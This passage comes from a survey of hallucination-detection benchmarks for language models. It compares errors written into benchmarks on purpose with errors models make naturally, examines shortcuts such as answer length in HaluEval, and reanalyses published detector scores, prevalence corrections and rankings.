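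Benchmarks built from natural errors can have shortcuts too. Friel and Sanyal noticed that some of the accurate passages in the GPT-3 biographies used to test SelfCheckGPT were memorized word for word from Wikipedia. A model gives memorized text unusually high probability, so a detector based on word probabilities would perform better on these biographies than on ordinary writing.

The reply shows that natural errors don't guarantee a valid test, but it doesn't make constructed errors more realistic. Builders of tests with constructed errors can make new items whenever they like, which, as Qiu and colleagues point out, helps when a test has leaked into models' training data. But new items made by the same method will have the same kinds of error, even if the errors that models make have changed.

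### One wrong word or several

A language model predicts each word from the words before it, including its own mistakes. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, cites earlier work on how false words lead to more false words. An error edited into a finished text doesn't change the words after it, because they were already written.

This passage is true: "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815. She met Charles Babbage in 1833, as a teenager." If a program changes 1815 to 1825, the passage contradicts itself, because a girl born in 1825 was at most eight in 1833. A detector can find this error by subtracting the dates. A model that had written 1825 itself might continue, "She met Charles Babbage in 1833, as a small child." The two errors in this version are consistent with each other, so a detector needs outside knowledge to find either one.

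Natural errors are not always harder to detect than constructed ones. A model that goes wrong early may produce a mostly false biography, and a passage with several errors gives a detector more chances to catch at least one. The task also differs, because the detector has to find one false detail among true ones in an edited text, but may have to recognise that a consistent story is wrong in a natural output.

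Constructed errors differ less from model errors when a model is instructed to write them, because it writes the whole false answer and can keep it consistent. Editors who insert errors into existing text can also revise the surrounding text to match, as Qiu and colleagues did for their records of AI agents.

### Words the tested model did not choose

Some detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Suppose a model gives "1815" a probability of 0.90 and "1825" a probability of 0.01. If an editor inserts "1825", its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, and a detector will easily flag it. But this model would almost never write "1825". A model that does write it probably gave it a much higher probability, perhaps 0.60. Its surprisal would then be 0.5, which is no higher than that of many correct words.

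The scores of detectors that rely on word probability depend partly on how the editor chose the words to insert. Unlikely words make these detectors look too good, while using only likely words can make them look too bad, as may have happened in HaDes.

Constructed errors pose a similar problem for probes. A researcher can record a model's internal activations on any text by running the model over it. But activations recorded on a constructed error show how the model processes someone else's false statement, and they may differ from its activations when it makes up a false statement itself. *UHGEval* gives this as a reason to use freely generated text, which lets researchers compare a model's internal states on hallucinated and correct spans of its own writing.

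Hand-labelled outputs solve this problem only if the tested model wrote them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran their detectors on RAGTruth with Llama-3.3-70B. They describe RAGTruth as a benchmark on which the model responds freely, but the responses came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. Llama-3.3-70B only processed what those models had written. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA, reached an AUROC of 0.46 in this test. The probe did poorly at detecting other models' errors, but the test did not measure how well it detects Llama-3.3-70B's own.

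Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that average word probability barely separated false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth. They conclude that models assign high probability to their own wrong words. But people wrote the TruthfulQA answers and other models wrote the RAGTruth responses, so neither test measured the probability of words that Llama-3.3-70B chose itself.

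### No model to resample

Sampling detectors such as SelfCheckGPT compare an answer with further answers from the same model. If a model's answers vary between U.S. Highway 60 and U.S. Highway 70, it might give the wrong highway in its main answer and in six of ten further samples. Only four samples would contradict the error, so the detector would give the error a moderate score of 0.4.

In HaluEval, ChatGPT gave the wrong highway because it was instructed to give a false answer. If a researcher asks the question normally and supplies the passage, all ten samples may give the right highway, and the false answer gets the maximum score of 1. The detector then looks excellent because it was tested on an error the model doesn't make when asked normally. An edited text may not have come from a model, in which case the researcher has to choose one to sample from.

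Chen and colleagues used substitute models on every benchmark, taking three samples per question from GPT-4-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and comparing them with answers that mostly came from other models. With GPT-4-mini, SelfCheckGPT reached an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluEval, 0.73 on TRIVIA+ and 0.58 on RAGTruth. These scores fit the explanation above, since a capable model given the passage should usually contradict a deliberate falsehood. They don't prove it, because the answers in RAGTruth are also longer and contain more statements on which samples can differ.

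Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.43 for SelfCheckGPT on HaluEval, less than half of what Chen and colleagues found. One possible reason is the sampling temperature, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu's appendix gives as zero for all text generation. At that setting, a model always picks its most likely next word, so ten samples would normally be identical. Their main text, however, describes the samples as random. If the appendix is right, the comparison was unfair to every detector that depends on variation between samples.

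Builders can avoid the problem by having the tested model write the answers, as in *OpenHalDet*. There, the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's NLI version on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.53 on science to 0.81 on mathematics. *CHORD* (2026), which introduces a detector that compares several models' answers, uses HaluEval in a similar way. It gives the models HaluEval's questions and passages, has them write new answers without seeing ChatGPT's false ones, and uses the false ones only to help label the new answers. The errors in such a test are natural, but the benchmark is reduced to a set of questions, and its labels again depend on how well a program can match answers.

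### Shortcuts in HaluEval

Friel and Sanyal, who work for a company that sells a detector, considered including HaluEval in their own collection but rejected it. The false answers in its question-answering part averaged 66 characters, and the correct ones averaged 14. About 90% of the correct answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones.

In one item, the question is which city 750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are in. The correct answer, "New York City", has 13 characters. The false answer, "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York.", has 67. A reader could guess from the length which answer is false without knowing where either building is.

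By these figures, a program that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the false answers and wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones. On a balanced test, its accuracy would be 92.5% and its F1 0.93. ChatGPT was 62.6% accurate when Li and colleagues tested it on the same part of the benchmark.

The short answers are reference answers from HotpotQA, as Ravi and colleagues note. Friel and Sanyal wrongly describe them as ordinary ChatGPT output. The two classes differ in more than length, because one consists of short phrases from a question-answering dataset and the other of sentences written by a chatbot. Trimming the false answers to 14 characters would still leave differences in wording and punctuation.

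Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues more generally that false text written on instruction carries traces of the instruction. He also tested a detector that shows how much can be achieved on HaluEval without checking facts. It uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a direction in a high-dimensional space, and compares two angles:

SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, passage).

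A value below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the passage. Correct answers averaged 1.18 and false ones 0.91. The mean AUROC over five encoders was 0.805.

Marín takes this as a sign that unfaithful answers are not based on the passage and stay near the question. A simpler explanation may be that the false answer about the two buildings repeats most of the question, which would bring it closer to the question even if it named the right city. Marín himself expects encoders to place "Sydney" and "Canberra" about equally far from a question about Australia's capital, because the distances depend on shared vocabulary and context, not truth.

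### What PARALLAX measured

Hussain and Kantarcioglu make the strongest claim about shortcuts. They report that text similarity alone separates HaluEval's true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.98, and conclude that much of the reported progress in detection comes from how benchmarks are built. Their score, called TXTEMB, is

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)),

where r_hal is the false answer and r_ref the correct one. The function tfidf counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. The cosine is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

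The score therefore uses the correct answer, which a detector in use does not have. The formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, whereas AUROC needs a number for each answer. Comparing every answer with the reference would supply one, but HaluEval's correct answers are the references. "New York City" and every other correct answer would therefore score exactly 1, and any false answer with different words, such as the sentence about Albany, would score less. An AUROC near 1 would be almost guaranteed, even in a benchmark with no stylistic shortcuts. The published values are as low as 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu must have used a different calculation, which they do not explain.

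Hussain and Kantarcioglu justify this by saying that HaluEval puts both answers in one prompt, where a detector could compare them. But *CHORD* describes the right and false answers as separate fields, and *aiXamine* (2025), a paper on a platform for testing language models, says that each HaluEval prompt contains either factual or hallucinated content. The HaluEval score in *aiXamine* is the percentage of prompts that a model classifies correctly. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detectors saw both answers, that was due to how they set up their own experiment.

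They also misdescribe HaluBench as freely generated text labelled by an automatic judge. About two-thirds of its items come from HaluEval, and only the 6% from RAGTruth are ordinary model responses. The AUROC of 0.91 that SAPLMA and their own probe, DRIFT, reach on HaluBench is therefore mostly a score for constructed errors, which undermines their most positive finding, that the probes detect something real. SAPLMA also scored only 0.54 on HaluEval itself, the source of most of HaluBench, so the way the researchers presented the answers probably affected the scores more than the answers did.

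One experiment in *PARALLAX* bears directly on the argument from mismatch. The researchers replaced HaluEval's stored answers with newly generated ones, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The design is good because the questions and the detector stay the same. But the researchers do not say how they labelled the new answers, and the starting figure is uncertain. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in their main results, 0.91 in a table of statistical checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer between datasets, in the case where it was both trained and tested on HaluEval. If 0.64 is the right comparison, the new answers made almost no difference.

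Other figures conflict too. TXTEMB has an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results but about 0.50 in a diagram. In the introduction, every method's AUROC on RAGTruth is between 0.43 and 0.57, but the main results table includes one of 0.78 and another of 0.39. HaluEval's answer lengths show that it does have shortcuts, but the 0.98 is not good evidence for them.

### Detectors trained and tested on one benchmark

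Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each of three benchmarks and tested each copy on other items from the same benchmark. The copies reached F1 scores of 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Each copy could learn whatever distinguished hallucinated from non-hallucinated text in its own benchmark, so the scores measure how easily a trained detector can separate the two there. They don't show whether a detector trained on HaluEval would work on RAGTruth.

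The three F1 scores are not directly comparable, because half of HaluEval's answers are false and the other benchmarks have fewer hallucinations. The published figures make it possible to correct for this. If *P* is precision, *R* recall and *A* accuracy, the prevalence in the test must be

π = (1 − *A*) / [*R*(1 − *P*)/*P* + 1 − *R*].

The first term in the square brackets is the number of false alarms per hallucination, and the rest is the fraction of hallucinations missed. For RAGTruth, *P* = 0.644, *R* = 0.700 and *A* = 0.874, so π = 0.126 / (0.387 + 0.300) = 0.18. This is well below the 29% in RAGTruth's question-answering data as a whole. The detector's false-alarm rate *F* is then 0.387 × 0.183 / 0.817, or about 8.7%.

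If the detector kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on a balanced test, its F1 would be

2*R* / (1 + *R* + *F*) = 1.4 / 1.787 = 0.78.

Correcting for prevalence shrinks the gap between HaluEval and RAGTruth from 0.33 to 0.21, so prevalence explains about a third of it. The table shows the same correction for two detectors that were not trained on the benchmarks: a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with a fixed prompt, and SelfCheckGPT with samples from Claude. AUROC needs no correction because it does not depend on prevalence.

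| Detector | Benchmark | Published F1 | F1 at 50% hallucinations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | HaluEval | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| | RAGTruth | 0.671 | 0.78 | 0.871 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 0.663 | 0.75 | 0.777 |
| Claude judge | HaluEval | 0.825 | 0.83 | 0.815 |
| | RAGTruth | 0.617 | 0.83 | 0.825 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 0.694 | 0.78 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT | HaluEval | 0.869 | 0.87 | 0.906 |
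| | RAGTruth | 0.346 | 0.69 | 0.586 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 0.675 | 0.74 | 0.795 |

The corrected values for the fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT are approximate, because Chen and colleagues tuned those thresholds to each test set's actual prevalence.

The judge's published F1 is 0.21 higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, but the difference disappears at equal prevalence, and its AUROC is slightly higher on RAGTruth. The published gap is therefore not good evidence that constructed errors are much easier to find. The fine-tuned detector separated HaluEval's answers almost perfectly and RAGTruth's much less well. The argument from mismatch predicts this pattern if HaluEval's errors are no easier to check but have surface features that a detector can learn.

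The length rule also fits this explanation. Its F1 of 0.93 on HaluEval would beat the judge and SelfCheckGPT, and only the detector trained on HaluEval did better. Chen and colleagues also plotted the answers using embeddings from a language model. False and correct answers were separate on HaluEval but overlapped on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+.

This doesn't prove that the fine-tuned detector measured length. A direct test would be to show it only the answer, without the question and passage, or to retrain it on answers of matched length. The benchmarks also differ in subject, passage length and label quality. Mistakes in human labels would prevent even a perfect detector from scoring 0.996 on TRIVIA+.

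### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to make false text match the style of true text. They had a language model read batches of correct replies from a dialogue dataset, list features of their style, such as tone and length, and merge these lists into a short style guide. They then prompted a model to write false replies that followed the guide and contained a specified type of error. A judge chose the most convincing of several candidates.

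They did this for three dialogue datasets with six different models. Each finished set had 1,000 correct replies and 3,000 false ones: 1,000 nonsensical replies, 1,000 with wrong entities and 1,000 with irrelevant content. The style guide brought the false replies 7–12% closer to the correct ones, on an average of three measures of text distance.

The researchers then trained detectors on false replies made with and without each part of the method. The table shows average F1 over the three datasets.

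| How the model wrote the false replies in the test | Training on the same kind of reply | Average over all three kinds of training data |
|---|---|---|
| With style guide and specified error types | 0.938 | 0.908 |
| With specified error types only | 0.956 | 0.917 |
| With style guide only | 0.986 | 0.973 |

Matching style lowered F1 by only 0.01–0.02, which suggests that it did not remove a shortcut the detectors depended on. Specifying the types of error made a bigger difference, perhaps because the model produced more obvious errors when the types were not specified. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because there were three false replies for every correct one, and a program that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.86 for the false class.

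Two things could explain the small effect. The style guide may have missed features that a trained detector can still recognise, or the errors may have been easy to detect, since a nonsensical reply is obvious in any style. The results support both explanations to some extent. On one dataset, F1 was 0.95 for irrelevant content but 0.86 for wrong entities, which are harder to spot without checking. When Xie and colleagues tested detectors on false replies by models that had not written the training data, average F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.85, so the detectors had partly learned how particular models write. Mixing several models' replies in the training data raised the average from 0.85 to 0.88.

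Detectors also depended on having seen the type of error in training. Removing wrong-entity errors from the training data for the same dataset lowered F1 on those errors from 0.86 to 0.45. All of these tests used constructed errors, so they do not show whether matching style would help a detector find natural errors.

Another approach is to produce the faithful and the false text by the same process. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite chatbot responses into faithful and false versions, so a detector could not succeed merely by recognising GPT-4's style.

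Marín instead matched the lengths of correct and false answers. He built 212 pairs of answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. Each correct answer came from an authoritative source, and each false one came from a person who did not know the subject and answered from memory. For example, such a person might say that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 corrects how proteins fold, when it actually cuts DNA. The two answers in each pair had to be within 20% of each other in length. Correct answers averaged 55.6 words and false ones 57.3.

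Length does not distinguish the false answers from the correct ones in these pairs, and nobody told the writer to deceive. But one person wrote all the false answers, and the correct ones came from elsewhere, so a detector trained on the pairs could still learn to recognise that person's writing.

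## Whether results on constructed errors carry over to real ones

Belikova and Rykov warn that performance on synthetic data does not necessarily transfer to the errors models make on their own. "Transfer" can mean three different things here:

- a detector trained on constructed errors also finds natural ones;
- a detector scores about the same on both kinds of error;
- the detector that does best on constructed errors also does best on natural ones.

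A benchmark of constructed errors can overstate how well detectors work on natural errors and still rank the detectors correctly. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 on constructed errors and 0.75 on natural ones, while detector B has 0.85 and 0.65. Both score 0.20 higher on constructed errors, but A beats B on both kinds. The correct ranking is enough for someone who uses the benchmark only to choose between detectors.

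### Training on one kind of error and testing on the other

Summarization researchers raised doubts early on about training detectors on constructed errors. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) concluded that existing synthetic datasets were poorly suited to judging newer models such as BART on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Detectors trained on human labels, especially labels on small parts of a summary, could help researchers train more factual summarization models. Their criticism concerned the synthetic datasets of the time and did not extend to every way of constructing errors.

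CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, tested transfer between constructed and real errors in both directions. They had Llama-2-13B do three tasks: summarizing news articles, replying in a conversation using a supplied fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. They chose settings to produce plenty of both hallucinated and faithful responses. Three people labelled each response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. Their agreement on whole responses (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.39 for summaries, 0.50 for conversations and 0.55 for restaurants.

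For constructed errors in summaries, the researchers used BUMP, an existing dataset in which people had edited reference summaries. For the other two tasks, they left the response alone and changed the source. In one example, the response describes Elvis as one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and the original source describes him as one of the century's most significant cultural icons. The researchers changed the source to describe him as one of the century's least well-known musicians, which made the same response a hallucination. A detector cannot infer the label from the style of the response in these two datasets, because people wrote the responses in both classes.

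CH-Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-2-13B's activations as it processed the responses. The table gives F1 scores for whole responses. The last row shows random guessing tuned to maximize F1, which in practice flags nearly every response.

| Errors in training → errors in test | Summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural → natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Constructed → natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
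| Constructed → constructed | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural → constructed | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Guessing on natural errors | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The probe trained on constructed errors clearly beat guessing only on summaries, by 0.23. It beat guessing by 0.04 on conversations and not at all on restaurants. The constructed sets for those two tasks were at least as large as the natural ones, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the weak results. Editing the source may remove one shortcut, but a probe trained this way may still learn little about the errors a model makes. The tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

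Probes trained on natural errors did well on constructed ones in two tasks but failed on summaries. There, the probe's F1 was 0.17 on a balanced test, which means it caught only about a tenth of the edited errors. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that BUMP's different annotation instructions may be partly responsible.

The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. When the researchers trained them on natural errors from a different task, F1 was 0.65–0.67 on summaries and 0.81–0.84 on conversations, almost the same as when they were trained on constructed errors from the same task they were tested on. On the restaurant task, F1 was 0.71 after training on conversations and 0.06 after training on summaries.

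A probe may not need the activations of the model that made an error to detect it. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B process Llama-2-13B's responses, trained probes on the two models' activations, and found no significant difference in detection. However, the three models are closely related, so this is weak evidence about text written by people or unrelated models.

### Training that did carry over

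Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector on chatbot replies that GPT-4 had rewritten, and it did better on natural replies than any untrained detector they tried. They also trained the same small model on two older sets of constructed errors, HaluEval and FADE. FADE was made by altering names and other entities in human-written replies.

To find out how realistic the errors were, the researchers sorted samples of them by pattern. Among the natural errors, 54% added an unsupported attribute to something already mentioned, and only 5% introduced a new entity. The share that introduced a new entity was 16% for the rewritten errors, 37% for HaluEval's and 68% for FADE's. The middle column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each mix of patterns and the natural mix. The divergence is zero if the two mixes are identical.

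| Training data | Divergence from natural errors | F1 on natural replies |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | 1.53 | 0.625 |
| HaluEval | 0.67 | 0.702 |
| Rewritten replies | 0.34 | 0.762 |
| None (best untrained detector) | – | 0.687 |

The detector did better when the mix was closer to the natural one. The detector trained on FADE did worse than the best untrained detector. But there were only three datasets, so the pattern could have another cause. The FADE and HaluEval detectors were trained with human-written replies as correct examples, whereas GPT-4 rewrote the examples in both classes of the third set. When Zhang and colleagues used unaltered replies in place of the rewritten faithful ones, F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683. That supports making both classes by the same process, although the unaltered replies also contained more hallucinations.

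The results show that constructed errors can be useful training data. The researchers did not train a detector on human-labelled natural replies, so they could not measure how much better natural errors would have been.

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on constructed errors could find real ones in scientific peer reviews. A language model altered sentences in human-written reviews so that they misdescribed the paper under review. The researchers trained detectors on altered reviews from one conference, ICLR, and tested them on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another, NeurIPS. Two experts had already compared the NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 errors. These errors are real, but they are not natural errors in the usual sense of errors made by a language model, because human reviewers made them.

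| Detector | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on altered reviews | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on altered reviews | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

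After training, false alarms fell from 29.5% of correct reviews to 22.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 34.0% to 23.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is stronger evidence that training carried over than the result Lin and colleagues emphasize, that their trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20 errors. The same model caught 19 without training, and the untrained GPT-OSS-120B also caught all 20.

Twenty errors are also too few to establish perfect recall. A detector that catches 86% of errors in the long run would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 83% to 100%. Chance could therefore explain why Claude Opus 4.7 caught three fewer errors, but not why it raised 249 fewer false alarms.

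The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews, and experts had found errors in 20 of them, a precision of 7.4%. In a separate check, experts inspected 200 items that a detector had flagged in a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 errors, or 5.5%. In one of these, the reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it had used Phi-2. Lin and colleagues propose using the detector as a first filter and having a person or a stronger model check what it flags, which would reduce the number of reviews to check from 1,161 to 272.

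### Whether the score stays the same

On altered NeurIPS reviews, half of which contained an error, the trained Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 0.86. On the real reviews, it caught all 20 errors but raised 252 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.14. Most of this drop comes from prevalence, since only 1.7% of the real reviews contained an error. The published precision and recall on altered reviews, 0.87 and 0.85, imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 13% of the error-free ones (0.85 × 0.13 / 0.87). At the same rates, it would have caught 17 of the errors in the real reviews and raised 145 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.19.

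The detector's false-alarm rate also rose from 13% to 22%, probably in part because the altered dataset started from unusually reliable reviews. Lin and colleagues had kept only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, the summary on which the conference bases its decision. Real reviews also sometimes repeat exaggerated claims from the paper under review, and the detector flagged these as the reviewer's errors.

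Elsewhere, the share of hallucinations in each dataset explains very little of the difference in scores. In the restaurant task of CH-Wang and colleagues, the probe trained on constructed errors scored 0.99 on constructed errors and 0.71 on natural ones, although the two datasets had similar shares of hallucinations (50% and 54%).

*HalluGen* (2025), a study of image restoration, in which a program reconstructs a picture from degraded data, found a smaller drop in performance. A detector trained only on constructed errors had an AUROC of 0.91 on constructed errors that contradicted the data, 0.77 on constructed errors that added unsupported detail, and 0.73 on the output of real restoration programs. The researchers present this as successful transfer. The training did carry over, since 0.73 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a reader who saw only the constructed results would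 have expected a higher score.

A threshold chosen on constructed errors may not suit real text either. *Fact over Fiction* introduces a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation that reached an AUROC of 0.97 on constructed errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct translations in that test. The researchers then ran it on 1,485 translations from each of eight real systems. It flagged 51 translations from one of them, NLLB-600M. At a 4.5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 67 even if all 1,485 were correct, so all 51 could be false alarms. Nobody labelled the real translations to check, but the researchers acknowledge that thresholds tuned on balanced constructed data flag too much real output.

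*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, reports comparable detection rates for constructed and real errors. For six of nine error types, statistical tests also found no significant difference between the two in title length, number of authors or year. However, the benchmark has only 108 real entries, about 5 to 20 per type, so these tests could easily miss a large difference. The researchers say the sample is too small to show that the two kinds of error are equivalent.

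### Whether detectors keep their order

The most detailed comparison of rankings comes from machine translation. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators label the output of NLLB-600M in 18 translation directions. A translation counted as a hallucination only if it contained something completely unrelated to the source. The translators also labelled omissions, where part of the source was missing.

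For comparison, the researchers disturbed the model itself. They multiplied the output of the layers that carry information from the source to the translation by 0.3, so the source had less influence, and labelled the results by the same protocol. Because the model still generated the words, these errors count as elicited, and they depart less from natural errors than edited ones do.

The table shows the share of translation pairs that each detector ranked correctly by severity, averaged over the directions. Random guessing would score 0.5, as it does with AUROC.

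| Detector and what it uses | Hallucinations, natural | Hallucinations, disturbed | Omissions, natural | Omissions, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob: probability of the translation | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ALTI: how far the output depends on the source | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ALTIᵀ: how far each source word was used | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Attn-OT: unusual attention patterns | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
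| COMET-QE: estimated translation quality | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| LaBSE: similarity of meaning | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LASER: similarity of meaning | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| XNLI: entailment in both directions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The rank correlation between detectors' scores on natural and disturbed translations, calculated from these figures, is about 0.65 for hallucinations and 0.81 for omissions. But the detector that scores best on disturbed translations is not the best on natural ones in either case. For hallucinations it is ALTI, which scores 0.05 below the best detector on natural translations. For omissions it is XNLI, which scores 0.12 below the best, even though the correlation is higher.

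Dale and colleagues then matched the two sets so that they had the same numbers of each type of error from each source and translation direction. They concluded that the results still did not transfer, which is right for omissions but too pessimistic for hallucinations. For omissions, the correlation fell to about 0.67, and choosing XNLI would lower the score by 0.17. For hallucinations, the correlation rose to about 0.95, the five weakest detectors kept the same order, and LaBSE tied for first place on both sets. Differences in the mix of errors had apparently caused much of the original disagreement.

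A ranking can also change between two sets of natural errors. Of these eight detectors, XNLI ranked second at finding hallucinations and omissions together in natural translations between English and widely used languages, but last in translations between English and three languages with little training data. The rank correlation between the two groups of languages is about −0.1, so changing the language changed the ranking far more than disturbing the model did.

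Chen and colleagues found something similar for text benchmarks. By AUROC, SelfCheckGPT came second of three detectors on HaluEval, last on RAGTruth and first on TRIVIA+. The rankings on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, which both contain natural errors, differed more from each other than either did from the ranking on HaluEval, despite HaluEval's shortcuts. With three detectors this could easily be chance, but it suggests judging a constructed benchmark by whether it predicts the ranking on natural errors about as well as another natural benchmark would. SHEEP's human-written answers met that standard for image questions.

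The best recent evidence on text comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared 14 models. Models that did well on edited texts generally did well on natural errors too, but this pattern did not hold for agent records. None of the models had been trained on the benchmark's own edits.

Rankings are less trustworthy when some of the detectors were trained on the kind of error in the test. In all three of CH-Wang and colleagues' tasks, the probe trained on constructed errors beat the one trained on natural errors when the test used constructed errors, but lost when it used natural ones. A benchmark of constructed errors would therefore have ranked the probe that was worse at detecting natural errors first.

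Four of the HalluPeer detectors were tested on both altered and real NeurIPS reviews. The table compares their balanced accuracy, which does not depend on how common errors are.

| Detector | Altered reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on altered reviews | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on altered reviews | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 0.56 | 0.84 |

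The trained Qwen2.5-7B fell from first place on altered reviews to last on real ones. The exact order on real reviews is uncertain because there were only 20 errors, and catching two more would have brought it about level with the prompted models. Both trained detectors had a large lead over the prompted models on altered reviews, but on real reviews the trained Qwen3-32B led by only 0.05–0.06 and the trained Qwen2.5-7B had no lead. This is clearer evidence than the change in ranking that results on altered reviews may not carry over to real ones.

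The prompted Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the altered reviews but 19 of the 20 real errors. The real errors may have been easier to catch because they included only errors that two experts had noticed. Subtler errors that the experts missed would count as correct text.

### Testing when real errors are scarce

Sometimes there are too few natural errors for a comparison of this kind. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, worked with texts that the travel company Expedia generated from customer conversations, reviews and property data. They had too few hallucinated examples to test a detector, so they used GPT-4o to change a fact in each sentence or add a new one.

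Jing and colleagues agree that natural errors are more valuable, but argue that developers who lack them should still test, just as software developers routinely invent test cases for situations that have not yet occurred. They also argue that their results should generalize, because the source texts are noisy real data and some of the edits are subtle. One edit negates a statement that a pending card charge will be dropped automatically. GPT-4, the best of the prompted models they tested, gave the edited sentence the highest score for faithfulness.

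An edit that fools GPT-4 is hard to detect, but it may not resemble an error a model would make. Other edits are plainly artificial, such as an added remark that a booking cost about as much as an iPhone 14. The comparison with software tests is more convincing. Claude 3 Haiku rated sentences with an added fact an average of 3.1 points too high on a five-point scale, where each should have scored 1. A developer who needs to catch unsupported additions could reject Haiku for that reason, even without knowing how often such additions occur.

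A detector that does well on constructed errors may do less well on real ones. After Jing and colleagues trained HHEM, a small detector, on examples of added facts, its average error on sentences with added facts fell from 2.24 points to 0.21, but its error on correct sentences rose from 0.57 to 0.90. GPT-4o's edits produced all the false sentences in the test, so HHEM may have improved partly by learning how GPT-4o adds facts.
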